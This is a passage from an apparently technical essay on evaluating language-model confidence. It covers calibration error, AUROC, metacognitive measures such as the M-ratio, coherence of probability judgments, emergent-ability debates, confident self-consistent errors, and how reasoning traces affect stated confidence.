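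The constant model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. The varied model is underconfident by 0.1 on seven of its ten answers and overconfident by 0.4 on the other three, so its ECE is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.19$.

AUROC ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It compares every right answer with every wrong one, and counts a tie as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Big)$$

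Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and $\mathbf{1}[\ ]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The constant model has the same confidence in both answers of every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. The varied model has more confidence in the right answer of every pair, so its AUROC is 1. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every threshold.

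| Measure | Constant model | Varied model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.055 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.19 |
| RMS calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.23 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use this kind of constant predictor in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that calibration can't be the only criterion. AUROC can't be the only criterion either. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one.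 This person's AUROC is 1, but anyone who took the 99% literally would be badly misled.

The conflict in the table is an extreme case. Matta and colleagues compared three ways of getting confidence from a small reasoning model on 1,500 short factual questions, and answer consistency did best on both measures, with an RMS calibration error of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.825. Stated confidence had 0.778 and 0.559, and P(True) had 0.700 and 0.596.

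### What distorts the scores

ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins. If all ten of the varied model's answers go into one bin, its average confidence of 0.75 is close to its accuracy of 0.70, and ECE is 0.05 instead of 0.19. The underconfidence on right answers cancels part of the overconfidence on wrong ones. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, so wide bins tend to make a model look better calibrated than it is.

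Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds few answers and its accuracy is partly luck. A model whose answers each have a 70% chance of being right will get exactly seven out of ten right only 27% of the time. If it always gives its confidence as 0.7, its ECE over ten questions will average 0.11, even though its true calibration error is zero. A perfectly calibrated model that spreads its confidence evenly over ten bins will have an average ECE of about 0.10 on 100 questions and 0.01 on 10,000. With twenty bins, the average on 100 questions rises to about 0.14. An ECE of 0.08 on a small test may therefore be due entirely to chance.

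ECE also depends on accuracy. If a model's confidence is 100% on every answer, its ECE equals its error rate, so it is 0.40 at 60% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%. The second model would look much better calibrated, although neither model's confidence is useful. So when a new model beats an old one on both accuracy and ECE, the better ECE may only reflect the better accuracy.

ECE also depends on the mix of questions. A model that always says 0.7, and is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of physics questions, has an ECE of 0 on an even mixture and 0.20 on each subject alone. Matta and colleagues go further and consider only the questions that a model got wrong, where any confidence above zero is miscalibrated. But nobody could pick out those questions without the answer key, so no forecaster could pass that test. Dividing the questions by subject is fairer, because a user knows the subject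 in advance.

Newer measures repair some of this:

- Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid the situation where nearly every answer lands in the top bin and a handful of strays fill the others.
- Debiased versions of the RMS error subtract the part of each squared gap that luck would produce, which is about $a_b(1-a_b)/(n_b-1)$. The correction is itself an estimate, and it is zero for a bin whose answers are all right or all wrong, however few they are.
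- Smoothed versions drop the bins and average the gap over answers with similar confidence, giving the nearest ones the most weight. No answer can then change the result by crossing a bin edge, though someone still has to decide how near is near.
- Another approach fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy and reports how much the Brier score improves when the curve's values replace the model's.

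None of these repairs counts against the constant model, because it really is calibrated.

All the scores also assume that the marks are correct. Random marking errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. If right and wrong answers are equally common and a fraction $p$ of the marks flip at random, a formula from Ielanskyi and colleagues gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

If 10% of the correct/incorrect marks are flipped at random, a score of 0.80 falls to 0.74. Random flips affect every method alike. Marking errors that depend on the answer are worse, because they can change which method or model ranks first.

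In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) first found that, across four small models, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. He then discovered that his marking program missed right answers inside longer sentences. It had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, because some models wrote longer answers. After he corrected the marks, the perfect inverse ranking weakened on one question set and disappeared on the other.

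### Knowing and knowing that one knows

Steyvers and Peters' warning that AUROC changes with accuracy can be stated precisely using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. Suppose an observer must say whether a sentence comes from speech or writing. The theory assumes that each sentence produces a single quantity of evidence, which follows one bell curve for spoken sentences and another of the same width, centred at a higher value, for written ones. The observer says "written" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

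The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the observer can do the task, whatever the threshold:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of written sentences the observer calls written, and $F$ is the share of spoken sentences it calls written. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, $d'$ is about 2.

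In this theory, confidence comes from the same evidence as the answer. The further the evidence lies from the threshold, the surer the observer should be, so $d'$ limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. If the observer favours neither answer and its confidence uses all the evidence, AUROC is about 0.66 when $d'$ is 1, 0.80 when it is 2, and 0.90 when it is 3. AUROC rises only because the task gets easier, since the observer is equally good at judging its own answers in all three cases.

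Meta-$d'$ corrects for this. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the researcher actually saw. The M-ratio divides it by the real $d'$:

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and 0.7 means that they use only part of it. The ratio can also exceed 1, which indicates, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), that the confidence ratings draw on information beyond what was used to answer. This might happen if a model checked its work before rating it.

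Servajean and Servajean measured the ratio in three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". It also rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Each combination of model and task used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models lost some, but not most, of the available information.

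For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC changed significantly from one task to another, but the M-ratio did not. The changes in AUROC closely followed $d'$. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC. A researcher who had only the AUROC figures would have concluded that DeepSeek was better at assessing itself, when it mostly had an easier task.

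The correction relies on a theory that requires the two bell curves to have equal or nearly equal widths and the task to have exactly two possible answers. Servajean and Servajean also mention that researchers have recently disputed whether the M-ratio is fully independent of task performance, even in people.

The two-answer requirement rules out most questions people ask language models. An open question such as "In which city did Mozart die?" has no second alternative from which to calculate $d'$. Some researchers substitute "right" and "wrong" for the two alternatives. Cacioli shows that $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then come from the same table of figures, so their ratio stays close to 1 whatever the model does. He made this mistake in an earlier version of his paper.

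His replacement is the share of the uncertainty about right and wrong that confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

$H$ is entropy, the measure of spread used for semantic entropy, and $I$ is how much knowing the confidence reduces that entropy. The constant model scores 0 and the varied model scores 1. On trivia questions, Cacioli's four models scored between 0.151 and 0.300. This measure needs no bell curves and works for any kind of question, but it doesn't replace the M-ratio because it doesn't estimate how much evidence the model had. A low score could therefore come from poor self-assessment or from a hard task. Cacioli notes that dividing by $H$ made practically no difference on his data.

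### Checks that need no answer key

Probabilities can also be shown to be wrong without checking the facts. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a claim a 0.7 chance of being supported and a 0.6 chance of being unsupported. A claim is either supported or not, so the two probabilities should sum to 1, not 1.3. Probabilities that obey such rules are called coherent.

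A classic argument for coherence uses bets. Someone might give a claim a 70% chance of being supported and a 60% chance of not being supported. If they accepted those figures as fair prices, they would pay \$0.70 for a ticket worth \$1 if the claim is supported and \$0.60 for a ticket worth \$1 if it isn't. The two tickets cost \$1.30 together and always pay \$1, so the buyer loses \$0.30 either way.

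The Brier score leads to the same conclusion. Lowering both figures by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, reduces the sum of the squared gaps for the two statements from 0.45 to 0.405 if the claim is supported, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it isn't. The incoherent pair scores worse in both cases, and mathematicians have proved that this holds for incoherent probabilities in general.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested four models of the time, two from OpenAI and two from Meta. They used 24 pairs of events, such as a random day in England being rainy and being cold. They asked for the probabilities of single events and of combinations, each in a separate prompt, and put the replies into sums that should equal zero. One of them was

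$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

The models' sums were often above zero, in the same pattern psychologists have found in people. Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs were near zero, those with one extra plus sign were too high, and those with two extra were even higher. The larger models deviated less.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment in which people imagine a few cases and then shift their estimate towards 0.5. If this shift turned true values of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50 into 0.33, 0.25 and 0.50, the sum above would be 0.08 instead of 0. They suggest that next-word prediction amounts to a similar calculation, but this is a conjecture, since a rival theory based on random noise also fits the models' replies. Even a model that answered 0.5 to every question would show the pattern, though its deviations would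 be larger.

The simplest test of coherence is whether the probabilities a model gives to an event and its negation sum to 1. This test can't detect a bias that pulls both probabilities equally towards 50%. For example, if 0.30 becomes 0.33 and 0.70 becomes 0.67, they still sum to 1. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of coherence, although failing it is a clear fault.

The probabilities a system gives for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but some systems fail this test. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, with its reasoning turned off. They used 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels. The systems gave a probability for "the label is X" and, separately, for "the label is not X". The sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.064 for Jev, 0.122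 for Qwen's stated probabilities and 0.293 for Qwen's token probabilities.

When Li and colleagues measured Qwen's confidence by its token probabilities, the model answered "no" to both statements in 196 of 480 pairs. When they used the probabilities it stated, it erred the other way, more often answering "yes" to both. Since the direction of the error depended on how confidence was measured, it would be rash to attribute either error to the model's underlying judgment.

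Jev did worse when there were three possible outcomes. Its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. It gave too much probability to single labels and too little to "X or Y". Those errors would be consistent with a pull towards 50%, but its answers to "not X" don't fit that explanation.

Newer models with reasoning do better on negation. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions about the 2020 American election that people had answered at the time. Unlike people, GPT-5 gave almost perfectly coherent probabilities for events and their negations. But it still sometimes rated a combination of two events as likelier than one of them alone, which can never be true.

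A model's probabilities for an event and its complement should sum to 1, and asking for them in separate prompts tests this better than asking for both in one. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), a Gemma model that saw a dice event and its complement in the same prompt, and could reason before answering, gave probabilities that almost always summed to 1. A model can easily do this by subtracting its first answer from 1.

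Confidence in answers can also be incoherent. Matta and colleagues added up the model's stated confidence in the different answers it gave to the same question. The total should be 1, but it was off by about 5 on average, as if the model were nearly certain of six incompatible answers.

They also used two-step questions, such as "Who is the mayor of the city where Mozart died?". Anyone who can answer that should be at least as confident about "Who is the mayor of Vienna?". The model's confidence, measured by answer consistency, was lower on the easier question in 31% of cases. Some of these reversals may be sampling noise, since each confidence estimate came from only 16 answers. Stated confidence was lower on the easier question in just 4.9% of cases, but only because it was close to 100% on both questions.

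The most demanding recent test is by Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*. It uses the law of total probability, by which the probability of an event must equal its average over the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives their track records. Given this information, the chance that a particular source is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so its overall chance of closing is $0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$. Potash asked seven current models for each of these numbers in separate prompts and compared each model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one implied by its other three answers.

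The models had little trouble with simple checks, and every model's probabilities for the possible circumstances summed to almost exactly 1. On the full test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. The inconsistencies were worst when questions involved several linked claims and gave evidence in words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

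Within every model, more incoherent answers tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A user can still use incoherence to find suspicious answers without knowing the right ones. But it doesn't show which estimate to trust, since the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the estimate built from the parts was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

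Coherence doesn't require knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass all their tests without reading the text, by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3.

But an incoherent answer can occasionally show what went wrong. One of Potash's items describes 300 batteries from two production lines and asks for the probability that a randomly chosen battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. The right answer is 60.5%. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, which is exactly the share of slowly charged batteries that did keep their capacity. That figure is too high because most of those batteries came from the more durable line. In separate prompts, DeepSeek had correctly given the size and success rate of each line, which together yield 60.5%. It therefore most likely answered a question about the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly,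 whereas an accuracy score would have shown only that the answer was wrong.

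## What probability on wrong answers shows

Suppose two models answer a question with four options, where B is correct. The first puts a probability of 0.51 on A and 0.47 on B. The second puts 0.97 on A and 0.01 on B. Both put 0.01 on each of the other options. Both models choose A, so they have the same accuracy on this question, but the first has a log score of −ln 0.47 = 0.76 and the second has a log score of −ln 0.01 = 4.61, where lower is better.

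The first pattern suggests a near miss. At a temperature of 1, the model would answer B on almost half its attempts, and a small change to the prompt might put B ahead. The second pattern suggests a firm misconception, since a set of ten attempts would contain no B about 90% of the time.

The figures alone do not establish either reading. The near miss could come from almost complete reasoning, or from discarding two implausible options and guessing between the rest. It could also come from a bias towards the letter A, which a researcher could check by shuffling the options. The apparent misconception could come from a misread question or a faulty answer key. Training may also have exaggerated the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected one model's overconfidence by using a temperature of 2.5, which would change the second model's probabilities from 0.97 and 0.01 to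 0.68 and 0.11. If the model wrote a reasoning trace first, 0.97 may only mean that the trace ended in A.

The log score uses only the probability of the right answer. A third model that put 0.47 on B and spread the rest evenly over the other three options would also score 0.76, but it would get the question right.

### Why accuracy is hard to predict

This gap between the log score and accuracy matters for predicting how good a larger model will be before paying to train it. The average log-probability a model gives to ordinary text improves very regularly with the amount of computation used in training, but test scores are much less regular. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the step at which the regularity disappears.

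They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of open models: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. For each question, they followed the probability of the right option, $y^*$, through the calculation that ends in a mark:

$$\log P(y^* \mid x) \;\to\; P(y^* \mid x) \;\to\; \frac{P(y^* \mid x)}{\sum_j P(y_j \mid x)} \;\to\; \text{accuracy}$$

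The third quantity is the renormalised probability. At each step, the researchers measured how strongly each question's score correlated with compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 using log-probabilities. Turning log-probabilities into probabilities did not change the correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Renormalising cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and converting the result to accuracy cut it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

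Whether a model picks the right option also depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong ones. If the right option has a probability of 0.4, the model picks it when the others have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but not when a single wrong option has 0.6. A model can therefore start getting a question wrong while giving the right option more probability. For example, a larger model might raise the raw probability of the right option from 0.02 to 0.04, and that of its only close competitor from 0.01 to 0.08. The right option's log-probability rises, but its share of the two options' combined probability falls from 67% to 33%.

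Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. This may be because larger models are better at producing the right kind of answer, such as a city when the question asks for one. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them was close to having the highest probability.

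The Brier score didn't restore predictability. It avoids all-or-nothing scoring, but it uses the renormalised probabilities, and most of the predictability has been lost by that step. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for every question, though they leave open whether this would work.

Part of the final drop, from renormalised probability to accuracy, is an effect of the correlation measure. Even if every model above a certain size gets a question right and every smaller one gets it wrong, the correlation can't exceed about 0.87, because each answer is marked either right or wrong. If only the largest fifth of models get it right, the limit is about 0.69. This effect doesn't explain the earlier drop, from 90% to 40%. The models are now old and small, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the problem of the 0.4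 applies to any test that marks the most probable option.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The study grew out of a dispute about sudden improvements. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that large models have and small ones lack, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near chance across several model sizes and then rose sharply.

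Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing metrics produce many of these jumps. In the opening example, suppose A is the only serious rival to B, and successively larger models give B probabilities of 0.01, 0.30, 0.47 and 0.55. Their marks are 0, 0, 0 and 1, although the probability rises with each model. Exact-match marking of longer answers has a similar effect. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a five-token answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, $p^5$ rises from 0.03 to 0.33 to 0.77.

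"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using multiplication and addition problems and models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models got some answers exactly right. The paper also examined a published list of emergent abilities on the BIG-bench tasks and found that over 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score removed the jumps for LaMDA, a Google model family. The paper does not claim that all jumps are illusions.

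Jason Wei, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He agreed that a smooth measure would be valuable if it predicted the jump in accuracy, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one did. The 2024 results partly explain why such a measure is hard to find. Wei also pointed to tasks, such as writing words in the phonetic alphabet, where measures that give partial credit jump too.

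Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a more technical reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared them by pretraining loss (the average negative log-probability of the next token) instead of by size. On two large sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The probability that the models assigned to the right option showed the same threshold.

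The Brier score improved before the threshold, but this needn't mean that the models had learned any answers. A model that gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. One that picks an option at random and gives it 100% averages 1.5. A model that switches from random picks to equal probabilities therefore halves its score without getting any better at identifying the correct answer. Before the threshold, the Brier scores in this experiment were no better than 0.75. LaMDA's smooth curves might have a similar cause, so a steadily improving Brier score is weak evidence of steadily improving ability unless it is also better than the score from giving every option equal probability.

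Later studies disagree about whether the metric causes these jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models learning addition fall into two separate groups, good and bad, even on a continuous measure. But the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of several thousand models on twelve benchmarks that found no sharp transition on any of them. The metric probably creates some jumps and exaggerates others, but it can't explain those that remain when the measure is the probability of the right option. A jump in accuracy is poor evidence that a model has suddenly begun to reason in a new way, since a rise in that probability from 0.47 to 0.55 can produce one.

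### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model can put 0.97 on a wrong answer, as the second model in the opening example does, and still give the right one when someone asks differently. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in two sets of factual questions. They first kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. They took this as evidence that the model knew the answer.

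Next, they added a short introduction before the same questions. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a hard test, and Bob, the weaker one, answers the questions. Some of the answers were now wrong. They measured confidence in these wrong answers in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

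Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. About 20% of the basic Mistral-7B model's errors in the child version had a probability of at least 0.5. For the Mistral-7B model trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Google's Gemma 2 was no better with 27 billion parameters than with 9 billion.

These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under either introduction did so under both. Random sets of errors of the same size would overlap by less than 4%.

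In the Bob version, though, a model that predicts text well might give a wrong answer a high probability because a weak student would probably get the question wrong. Its confidence would then reflect what Bob would say rather than the facts, much as Wagner and Abend argue for token probabilities in general. The child version is less open to this objection, and it also produced confident errors. Even so, "knowledge" here means only reliable success under one kind of prompt. The results show that a probability of 0.97 on a wrong answer depends on both the model and the prompt, and doesn't prove that the model lacks the right answer.

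### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If a model's ordinary confidence is high on such errors, training might teach it to recognise them. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) tested what models learn from this kind of training. The study used ten small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without a reasoning trace.

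The researchers added a small output to each model, as Kadavath and colleagues had done for P(IK). They trained it, along with part of the network, to predict from a question and its options the probability that the model put on the right option. This probability is the share of attempts the model would get right at a temperature of 1. The researchers held back whole topics for testing. In medicine, for instance, they trained on topics including surgery and pharmacology and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

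Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with the target at only 0.04. After training, the new output correlated at 0.73 on the held-back topics. The method of getting the confidence also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to training alone, but the trained predictor was clearly useful.

The average hides where it failed. The researchers compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, which they call output consistency. It measures how concentrated the answer distribution is, whether or not the favourite option is right:

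$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the distribution and $M$ is the number of options. The result is 0 when the options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. It serves the same purpose as answer consistency but is calculated directly from the probabilities.

The two models from the opening example show why the distinction matters:

| Probabilities on A and B (B is right) | Chance of answering B | Output consistency |
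|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.97 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 and 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Confidence that tracks consistency is about right for the near miss and the confident right answer, but badly wrong for the firm misconception, which gets the same 0.88 as the right answer.

On the medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with the true target. Its confidence was often high on questions it almost always got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the level expected from guessing, though the model's chance of answering correctly was close to zero on many questions. Most models showed a similar pattern on the general academic questions.

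On arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence followed the target more closely than it followed consistency, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.84 respectively. The test topic, easy multiplication, was close to the training questions, which included harder multiplication and easy addition. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on medicine or academic subjects, their confidence followed consistency again.

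Yax and colleagues then measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. During training, the models' confidence first followed consistency and only later followed their accuracy on the training questions, though on arithmetic this change happened almost at once. What the models learned about their accuracy didn't carry over to new topics.

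The researchers suggest that consistency is a fact about the model's own state, which is available for any question, whereas accuracy on a topic is more like something an outside observer learns by watching the model's results. The new output sat at the end of the network, where the answer probabilities are almost ready to read, so it might simply have copied them. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the output halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency, while the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic nearly vanished. This makes simple copying from the final layer unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the model inspects its own uncertainty, because a predictor might also infer from a question's wording how concentrated the answers will be.

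The predictor's behaviour on distant questions isn't irrational either. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on one option in each of 100 questions and is right on 80 of them. If nothing distinguishes the 20 it gets wrong, the best prediction for every question is about 0.78. Like the constant model's 0.7, that prediction is well calibrated but can't be used to identify the errors. The experiment covers small models recalling facts, and a model that can check its answer by reasoning might do better.

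### Why repeated errors escape detection

Answer consistency can't reveal an error that the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, they found larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

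For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The second result follows almost by definition, because self-consistent errors have a semantic entropy of zero and a right answer can at best tie with that. The overall AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors. It would be about 0.80 here if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and about 0.54 if four fifths were.

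Other signals do somewhat better. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.63 on the self-consistent errors, and a detector trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.79, so that activity must differ somewhat between these errors and right answers. The same kind of detector did better on inconsistent errors, reaching 0.92.

Changing the prompt slightly doesn't seem to expose confident errors. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference in how much confident wrong answers and confident right answers changed under small disturbances. An answer's wording is also little help in identifying errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

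The problem may be worse in the models people use. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after the training that turns models into assistants. The researchers also took the questions that an assistant model had confidently answered wrong and sampled ten new answers to each. For 68.4% of these questions, all ten samples repeated the same invented answer.

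A second model can provide evidence that the first one lacks. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this by having a second model read the answer and adding its internal activity to the detector. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when one model showed little uncertainty, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. But the 9.6% comes from a single pair of models, and two models that learned the same common mistake from their training data would agree on it.

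## What longer reasoning and training do to calibration

A reasoning trace can contain evidence about whether its answer is right. A failed check, or a rival answer that still looks plausible at the end, is a reason for lower confidence that a model answering immediately would not have. Studies disagree about whether reasoning models use this evidence. One found them better calibrated than ordinary models in almost every comparison, while another found them badly overconfident. Both findings are probably right, because the studies compared the models with different things.

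### Does a trace improve stated confidence?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of trivia and four of harder multiple-choice questions. With each answer they gave one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

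Higher accuracy doesn't explain the reasoning models' better calibration. Writing out the reasoning barely improves accuracy on trivia, and on one of the trivia sets the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart (57.0% against 64.0%). Its ECE was still lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643). The non-reasoning models' confidence varied too little. On the other trivia set, TriviaQA, one of them gave a confidence of either 85% or 95% for more than 80% of its answers.

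In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. When an ordinary model's own result was missing from the options, it picked the closest option and lowered its confidence from 95% to 85%. Two confidence levels are enough for a respectable AUROC if most answers at the lower level are wrong.

They also stopped the models at 10% intervals through their reasoning and recorded an answer and a confidence each time. The reasoning models' calibration on trivia generally improved as they reasoned, although their accuracy hardly changed. The ordinary models showed no steady improvement, and on one dataset their Brier score was best before they had written anything.

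To find out which parts of a trace matter, the researchers edited the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it state its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Removed from the trace | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| The passage about its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
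| Alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| The whole trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the passage in which the model discussed its own confidence made little difference. Without the hedges, the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. The answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong, so AUROC rose even though the stated confidences were too high. Removing the alternatives and the backtracking did the most damage and was the only edit that clearly worsened both calibration and discrimination.

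I would read that last result cautiously if it stood alone, because the editing itself could produce it.

The pruned trace kept only the passages that supported the final answer, so anyone who read it would be more confident in that answer. The experiment does show that this model's stated confidence depends on the text of its trace, since confidence changed a lot while accuracy barely changed.

The effect doesn't require special training. Yoon and colleagues gave ordinary models three examples of reasoning traces with backtracking and asked them to reason in the same way. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%. But extra length alone didn't consistently improve calibration when the researchers appended "Wait," to finished traces to make reasoning models continue.

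### Why another study found overconfidence

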